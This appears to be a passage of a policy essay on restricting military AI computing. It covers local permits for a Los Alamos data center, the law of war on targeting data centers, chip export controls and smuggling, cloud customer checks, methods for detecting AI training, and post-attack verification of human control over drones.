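- The planned 110-megawatt substation would match the current power use of the entire township, according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township passes moratorium on new major electric infrastructure* (2026). The university replies that it will pay for the substation and that residents' rates will not rise.
- The completed center could use up to 650,000 gallons of water a day. Ceccio put the utility's spare capacity at 8 to 10 million gallons a day, so the center would take between 6.5% and 8% of it. The university is also considering a closed cooling system that would need much less water.
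- Residents expect noise from the cooling equipment. The university expects it to be no louder than the equipment on its campus.

The power objection is the strongest of the three because the new demand is so large relative to the township. But engineers could address all three, or the university could do so by moving the center. Los Alamos had considered other locations, including an expansion in New Mexico, according to Government Technology. Moving the project would address Brown's objection but not Kim's.

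Permit law gives weight to the local objections and little or none to the moral one, so if opponents of weapons work argue openly that the township should deny water to stop nuclear research, they help the university's lawyers claim that the concern about water is a pretext. The university could also cite the timing as evidence, since the township requested the water moratorium only 15 days after its March resolution against Los Alamos.

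A legislature could make permits more useful for a computing ban by requiring the operator of a large facility to accept the model clause and agree to inspections before it opens. The state could withdraw the permit after a violation. The permit would then depend on what the computers are used for, for as long as the building lasts. This would work for a commercial data center but probably not for Los Alamos, because a state cannot dictate how a federal laboratory carries out its mission.

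### Could an enemy lawfully attack the center?

The township warned in its March resolution that the center would turn a civilian community into a "potential target zone", according to Bridge Michigan's *Locals to U-M*. Its supervisor, Brenda Stumbo, called the center a "Tier I High Value Target Risk" in an interview for Meerschaert's *Ypsilanti Township to vote on resolution opposing Los Alamos facility* (2026). Grasso and Mason replied that no state or federal agency had given the center that label, which came from the township's resolution and its attorney's letters. Epperson's two physicists thought the center was unlikely to become a target. The fear is understandable after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, but those data centers were in a region at war and within easy range.

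Humanitarian law has no special category for data centers, so a data center is a military objective only if it meets the usual two conditions in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I. It must make an effective contribution to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. The United States is not a party to the protocol but uses nearly the same definition, and it interprets "military action" more broadly than many other states do.

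The Los Alamos building could meet the first condition, since the ICRC's 1956 list of military objectives included research centers for developing weapons. The second condition is harder to satisfy. Destroying computers that simulate how warheads will age over 20 years would gain an enemy little in a war that may last only weeks. The enemy would have a better case if the laboratory were using the computers to prepare warheads for deployment, or if the armed forces had moved their mission planning there. At least under the protocol, an attacker who is unsure whether a university's computing center serves a military purpose must presume that it is civilian.

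A smaller building next door would house the unclassified research. That building would remain a civilian object as long as nobody used it for military work, and an attacker able to hit the buildings separately could not treat them as one target. The attacker would also have to count the expected harm to people in nearby homes and schools, and cancel the attack if that harm would be excessive. Scientists do not become fighters by working on weapons, but they risk being harmed in an attack while they are inside a military objective.

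Article 58 of the protocol gives residents some support. It requires states, to the maximum extent feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The ICRC considers this duty customary law, which would bind the United States as well. Residents could not easily sue under it in a Michigan court, but it is a good reason to build the center farther from homes. It is also a reason for drafters to require separate buildings for military and civilian computing, so that an attack on the military building is less likely to shut down a hospital's records.

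### Licenses to export chips

A township can object only to computers within its borders, while export controls restrict what people in other countries can do with American technology.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export licensing system. An exporter first classifies the chip and checks whether its destination requires a license. The exporter then checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names companies and institutions subject to extra restrictions, and considers what the buyer will do with the chip. If a license is necessary, BIS reviews the parties and the risk that the chip will end up in China or contribute to military AI. The rules still apply after the chip leaves the United States, so a company in Singapore may need an American license to resell it to a company in Malaysia. According to a law-firm advisory on Mondaq, even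 a foreign data center that only houses a tenant's chips can be liable.

Some controls depend on the chip's performance and destination. Others are end-use controls, which can require a license even for an ordinary computer:

- Rules on weapons of mass destruction cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that could carry them. They also cover drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers in certain countries.
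- Rules on military end uses apply to China, Russia and a few other countries. They cover incorporating an item into a weapon, as well as using it to develop, produce or maintain one. For China they apply only to listed types of goods.
- Rules on military intelligence cover support for specified countries' military intelligence agencies.

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on how such controls can apply to training AI models for companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. A license may be necessary if the people involved know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A chip seller could need one before supplying a foreign cloud company that plans to do such training. The cloud company could need one to do the training on chips it already owns, and so could an American who helps with the work.

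This is the closest existing measure to the computing half of the ban, because it restricts calculations according to their military purpose. However, it was guidance on existing rules, not a new prohibition, and it left out many military uses. Training a model to aim a Chinese artillery battery, for example, is plainly military, but it may fall outside the guidance because it does not involve a weapon of mass destruction and may not involve an intelligence agency. The ordinary controls on chips might still prevent it.

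### What an exporter has to know

End-use controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. The regulations define this to include awareness that such use is highly probable, which officials can infer if a person deliberately avoided the facts. The controls therefore cover an exporter who ignores a buyer's address at a missile factory, but probably not one who asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies. The model clause uses a similar standard for suppliers, so it would have the same weakness.

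For most other export violations, ignorance is no defense, though it affects the punishment. According to the Mondaq advisory, civil penalties can be as high as about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction for each violation, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company the right to export, which may harm the company more than a fine.

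Export controls do not apply to a Pentagon contractor who trains targeting software in Virginia, because nothing leaves the country and the customer is not a foreign army. The controls aim to preserve an American military advantage, and even perfect enforcement would not change that. Supporters of the ban can use the controls' definitions and investigators, but the controls are not a form of disarmament. Other governments may also resent rules that stop them from doing what the United States does.

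Export policy can also change quickly. The Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have restricted chip exports worldwide, and had not replaced it when the advisory appeared. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of certain advanced chips to customers in China.

### A smuggling case

That same month, the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips without licenses. They used false shipping papers to hide what the goods were and their destination. More than $50 million in payments had come from China. Investigators seized over $50 million in chips and cash.

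At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. If each performed 10^15 operations per second, they could together complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest runs in 2025, in about seven months. A scheme of this size could therefore matter to a developer of very large models. But engineers training software for a small drone would need only one of these chips, and no customs service can expect to find every chip.

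The license requirement depended on the type of chip and its destination, which prosecutors could establish from shipping and payment records. They did not have to show that anyone had used the chips for weapons. Proving a forbidden purpose would have required evidence from inside the buyer's organization in China. Officials enforcing a rule about purpose will often find it easier to prosecute a false statement or a missing license.

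### Locating exported chips

In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would direct BIS to require that exported advanced chips have a location-tracking mechanism. Senators added a companion version to their defense authorization bill, according to the Mondaq advisory. Whether the measure becomes law may therefore depend on the same negotiations as the Senate's rules on human judgment. Those negotiations had not ended by early December.

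One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but could not make it seem closer unless someone had stolen the key.

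The test would have made Hsu's scheme harder to hide, because chips that weren't in the country where they were supposed to be would have failed it. It would not show what a chip is calculating. A slow network can also cause a false alarm, so officials would need to investigate before punishing the owner.

It also would not stop a developer in Beijing from renting chips that really are in Singapore. The Commerce Department has generally treated renting out computing as a service, not as an export of the chip. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control such rentals. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it will expire on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate also passes it. Enforcement would have to rely on the cloud company, because no chip crosses a border for customs officers to inspect.

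### What a cloud company could have to ask

Banks already have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar duties for American cloud companies. The rule would have required them to collect and verify a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and contact details, and to record the IP addresses used to reach the account. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models capable of assisting cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

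The proposal was a start, but it covered only foreigners and mostly asked who they were. Enforcing the model clause would require cloud companies to ask domestic customers about their work as well:

| Duty | What the law could require |
|---|---|
| Ask | Who owns the customer, whether it will resell access, whether the work is for a weapon, and whether that weapon is on the prohibited list |
| Record | The verified identity, a signed statement of purpose, the chips and hours used, linked accounts, and requests for technical help |
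| Report | False identities, refusals to answer, attempts to split one job among several accounts, and help requests that suggest a prohibited weapon |

Suppose a drone maker rents chips for a weekend and signs a statement that it is training software to recognize vehicles. If the drone actually targets people, the cloud company has no obvious way to detect the lie. The statement is still useful because inspectors who later find the drone can compare the two, and the customer cannot claim to have misunderstood the rule. Technical monitoring might reveal the lie earlier, but that is a separate question.

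The better approach here is to ask everyone who rents AI chips a few brief questions and investigate only when the answers look wrong. A threshold based on the amount of computing would not help, because one low enough to include the drone maker would also include students, game studios and companies that count cars.

Even a good check would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is developing a prohibited weapon, and the check flags 90% of those customers and 1% of the others. Out of a million customers, it would flag 90 weapons developers and 9,999 innocent customers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged customers would be weapons developers. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023, partly because a bank risks more by failing to report than by reporting too much. Cloud companies would have the same incentive.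 Officials should therefore specify what to report and have enough investigators to read the reports.

Reporting every customer who mentions defense would also expose legitimate secrets. A company studying how to defeat enemy drones would not want its plans in a large government database, and neither would the army paying for the research. The cloud company could instead keep each customer's statement of purpose and hand it over only if an investigator had specific grounds for requesting it.

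Customer checks have an advantage over export licenses because a legislature can apply them to arms companies at home, including those working for its own armed forces. Reports from these checks should go to an independent inspector with security clearance. If they went to the defense ministry, the ministry would be supervising its own suppliers, and the law would work only against companies the government already distrusted.

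Customer checks don't cover an army that owns its computers, because no provider is there to question it. A company can avoid the checks by moving its work to a cloud service in a country that doesn't require them. The table compares these limits with those of permits and export licenses.

| Power | Who can use it | Against whom | Who remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site approval | Local governments | Private developers | Michigan's public universities, federal facilities, and developers who build elsewhere |
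| Water and power moratoria | Local governments and utilities | New facilities that need the service, if the courts accept the reasons | Existing facilities and projects that can wait |
| State data center laws | State legislatures and governors | Private companies, and public universities if the state constitution allows it | Federal facilities and projects in other states |
| Export licenses | The US Commerce Department | Foreign buyers and anyone who supplies them with controlled chips | American forces and their domestic contractors |
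| Chip location checks (proposed) | The US Commerce Department | Foreign owners of exported chips | Customers who rent chips remotely |
| Customer checks (proposed) | National legislatures and regulators | Cloud companies and their customers, including domestic arms makers | Armies and companies with their own computers, and customers of foreign clouds |

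## Verifying what a data center is used for

Permits, export licenses and customer checks work only if somebody can find out what the computers are doing. Inspectors would have to establish where the chips are, how much computing they do, and what it is for. They could determine the location fairly well and the amount roughly, but the purpose, which the model clause depends on, is much harder to establish.

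### Finding the chips and measuring their use

A large data center is hard to hide because it may use as much electricity as a town, and its cooling equipment gives off heat visible in infrared satellite images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats remote methods like these as a good starting point because they do not need the other government's consent. But they reveal little about software, and they can miss facilities a government is determined to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for hidden buildings.

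A chip register would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. This is feasible because few factories can make such chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. Location checks like those in the Chip Security Act could confirm the recorded locations. Inspectors would have to trace chips sold before the register began.

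Electricity use gives a rough estimate of how much a facility computes, and cloud companies' billing records show how many chips each customer rented and for how long. Some chips already count their own operations, but their manufacturers designed the counters to find software faults, not to stop owners from changing the numbers. Tamper-resistant meters have been proposed but not built. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and getting the meters into enough chips would take another four years.

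Signed hardware reports could also reveal which software a chip is running. The chip would sign each report with a secret key, as in a location check, so that nobody without the key could forge it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses extending such reports to cover how much computing is done and how chips are connected. Nvidia's H100 can already sign reports, but Ansari notes that the feature did not yet cover work spread over many chips, which includes all large training runs.

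The table uses Ansari's ratings of how ready each method is, except for the whistleblower rating, which comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where large facilities are, and roughly how much they compute | Usable now |
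| Cloud billing records | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, but not for privately owned chips |
| Chip register | Where each chip should be | Needs engineering, but no new research |
| Tamper-resistant meter in the chip | The exact amount of computing | On paper only |
| Signed hardware reports | Which software ran | In commercial use for single chips; not secure enough for a treaty |
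| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a model came from the declared data and code | Needs research |
| Inspections | What equipment and records are on site | Usable now, with consent |
| Whistleblowers | What the work is for | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |

### Detecting AI training

Researchers have made the most measurable progress on the narrower question of whether chips are training an AI model or doing something else. During training, the chips' power use regularly rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results.

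Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran about 160 tasks on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier used nine readings that the chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. It recognized training with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of other tasks for training. When they disguised training as other work in ways the classifier had not seen before, it averaged 92.2%, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. The chip's owner could also falsify the readings, so the method needs tamper-proof counters to work against a dishonest owner.

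In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. Their classifier caught the most effective disguise between 48% and 88% of the time, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. But they wrote that rule after studying the disguise, so it may not help against a new one. They also tested only one chip. A regulator would need to install and guard a sensor on every chip it wanted to monitor.

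A single power meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea in simulations. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so judging each one separately would produce about three false alarms a day at a facility that was not training AI. Combining evidence from many periods cut the false-alarm rate to roughly 0.1% for a whole day. The best disguise hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a day the method still caught 87% of the disguised runs. The disguise also required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

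These numbers are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. Their method detects a rhythm, so other repetitive work can trigger it. The training run they looked for also used 90% of the facility's computing power, whereas work on one chip in a facility with 13,000 chips would use less than 0.01%.

None of the three classifiers can tell whether a model is for a weapon or a traffic camera.

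### How little computing a recognition program needs

ResNet-50 is a standard program for recognizing objects in photographs. Its usual training set contains 1.28 million images, and training goes through all of them 90 times. The program needs about 8 billion FLOP to process one image. Training triples this, because calculating how to adjust the program takes about twice as much computing as producing an answer. The total is:

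1.28 million × 90 × 8 billion × 3 ≈ 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly 3 × 10^18.

A chip that sustains 10^14 operations per second would finish training the image-recognition model in just under eight hours. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models, 10^25 FLOP, is about 3.6 million times the computing this training requires. A program that recognizes tanks from the air might need more or sharper images, but even a hundred times as much computing would be only 1/36,000 of the threshold.

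A much lower threshold would bring back the problem with customer checks, because it would cover everyone who rented one chip for an afternoon.

Accounting for a facility's total computing would not catch such programs either. A data center with 13,000 chips provides 312,000 chip-hours a day. Even if inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 1% would be enough to train ResNet-50 about 400 times. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

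### Weapons work that needs large facilities

Training a large language model takes thousands of chips and several months, so inspectors could find the facility and measure its power use. A computing ban could therefore be enforced against a government that trained its own very large model to plan operations or coordinate attacks across a front, or that ran simulated battles on thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule on very large military models could restrict their training data, for example by limiting the use of weapons data.

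Even this category has a large gap, because an army can instead use a special version of a company's general model, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Large projects may also become easier to spread across sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

Detailed simulation of nuclear weapons also needs very large machines, such as El Capitan, but a threshold for AI training does not cover it. A classifier that looks for AI training would put warhead simulation in the same category as weather forecasting, so a state that wanted to ban nuclear simulation would need a separate limit for it.

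### What inspectors would need to see

Training consists mostly of multiplications and additions, whatever the finished program is for. One developer might train a program to find tanks in photographs, and another might train the same program to find delivery vans, using the same number of photographs. Both would use the same chips for the same time, and inspectors could not distinguish them by measuring power use. Signed hardware reports might prove that each developer ran the code they declared, but if the code was identical, the reports would not show which developer was training a program to find tanks.

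The general-purpose criterion makes intent decisive, so inspectors need evidence of intent. That would include:

- the training images, their labels, and the tests that the developers used to measure success;
- the code that determines what happens after the software recognizes something;
- contracts, specifications and messages about the product;
- the device that will run the finished software; and
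- private interviews with the people who did the work.

Most of this evidence is outside the data center. Visiting it is still useful, because inspectors can check a customer's declaration against what the machines processed.

Employees often know what a project is for, so whistleblowers can reveal things that sensors cannot detect. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs of a weapons program that outsiders had only suspected. He then spent 18 years in prison, so a treaty that relies on whistleblowers should also protect them. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could start soon, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A team of three training software for a small drone may easily keep the work secret.

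### Inspections under other treaties

Many arms control agreements have no way to check compliance. Uppsala University (2026) puts the share with no oversight at nearly 40%.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has one of the most developed verification systems. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, inspectors measure it, and cameras and seals help guard it between visits. This works partly because a bomb needs a substantial amount of material, and the IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared activities. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

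*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI. Baker and colleagues require inspectors both to check declared computing and to look for undeclared computing, and Iraq's nuclear program is a good reason for requiring both. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets a less helpful precedent by not requiring the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France to accept the agency's inspections. An AI treaty that exempted the same countries would leave out most of the world's largest data centers.

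The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all its members. Its inspectors regularly visit declared chemical plants, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment unrelated to the complaint. No member appears to have used this power, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the member that requested it.

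The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Negotiators spent years drafting one, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. A laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines.

Training software for a small drone is much more like this biological work than like handling plutonium. It needs little equipment, all of it common, and anyone can copy the result. Large data centers are more like nuclear plants, so a treaty could reasonably require inspections of them and rely on the ban on the weapons themselves for everything smaller.

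### Proving compliance without revealing the work

Inspectors who saw enough data, code and designs to rule out a prohibited weapon would also learn a great deal about lawful ones. Governments would worry that inspectors might pass this information to an enemy, and companies would worry that they might pass it to a competitor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes this conflict between transparency and security as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. In Geneva, Türkiye had already ruled out sharing source code and training data, although nobody there had proposed inspecting a data center.

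Nuclear experts have faced the same problem of verifying something without revealing its secrets. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could measure a warhead component behind a barrier and show inspectors only whether it met agreed criteria. Governments never used the equipment for actual inspections, but it demonstrated that such a check is possible.

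Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have examined thoroughly enough to trust. It could be combined with methods that Ansari and Baker and colleagues describe:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model and gives inspectors a hash of each one, the same kind of short code that could protect a drone's log.
2. The inspectors later choose a few parts of the training run at random.
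3. The developer loads the saved copies, data and code for those parts into the trusted data center, which repeats the calculations.
4. The trusted data center tells the inspectors only whether the results match and whether the data and code pass agreed tests.
5. The inspectors compare the declared computing with the original facility's power use, to see whether there was room for another large project.

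This procedure is still a proposal. Ansari rates the methods for proving how a model was trained as needing research. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data center computing after about five years of serious effort, but not today. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, rating verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same five years. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

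A rule that nobody may exceed 10^25 FLOP without registering can be tested with simple arithmetic. A ban on software for drones that target people is harder to check, because the test has to distinguish that software from a pedestrian detector for cars. Better cryptography would let inspectors run such a test in secret, but somebody still has to invent it.

### Checking human control after an attack

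Data center inspections would miss most drone software, so the weapons prohibition needs its own verification. Inspectors can test a drone's target profile, timer and recall command, but the physicist Jürgen Altmann points out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that these tests prove little about later use. Armies would resist showing inspectors their software and could replace it as soon as the inspectors left. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

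Altmann's answer is to check attacks after they happen, an idea he and Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013. ICRAC (2018), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has also recommended it. The system would work as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. The weapon keeps its own record of when it fired.
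2. The station and the weapon each calculate a hash of their record. The station immediately sends its hash to the weapon, which stores it.
3. A treaty organization collects the hashes, while the army keeps the full records.
4. Months later, when the information no longer helps an enemy, the organization requests the records of some attacks and checks them against the hashes.

Besides exposing altered records, the hashes would be evidence that the station and the weapon were in contact at the time of the attack, because the weapon holds a copy of the station's hash.

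The organization could examine a random sample of attacks instead of every one. If 2% of an army's attacks had missing or altered records, a sample of 149 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those attacks. The organization could also investigate suspicious events, such as a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

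Records of this kind might help settle disputes like the one over the Kargu-2 in Libya, where, according to Lawfare, a Turkish official denied the UN panel's account. But an army could leave an illegal attack out of its records. Investigators would then need wreckage, witnesses or video to show that the attack took place before they could ask why it had no record.

Many drones also destroy themselves when they strike. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before impact, but the army would then hold all the evidence. Jamming can also cut a drone's contact with its operator. If the drone continues to a target the operator has already chosen, it is not autonomous under the Geneva definition, but there would be no record of a radio link at the moment of the strike. A fair rule would have to accept a record from the moment the operator chose the target.

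The proposal best suits a treaty that requires a person to control every attack. If the treaty allowed some drones to choose which tanks to attack within set limits, the records would also have to cover the area, duration and number of attacks. In either case, armies would need to test operators with false targets.

Altmann expects the cost to be small because armies already record their remote attacks. But engineers still have to build and test the system, and someone must study how an army might cheat. Before agreeing on a treaty, states could try the system by depositing hashes of their recordings with an intermediary they trust. If someone later accused an army of letting a machine choose its targets, the army could release its recording and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had changed it.
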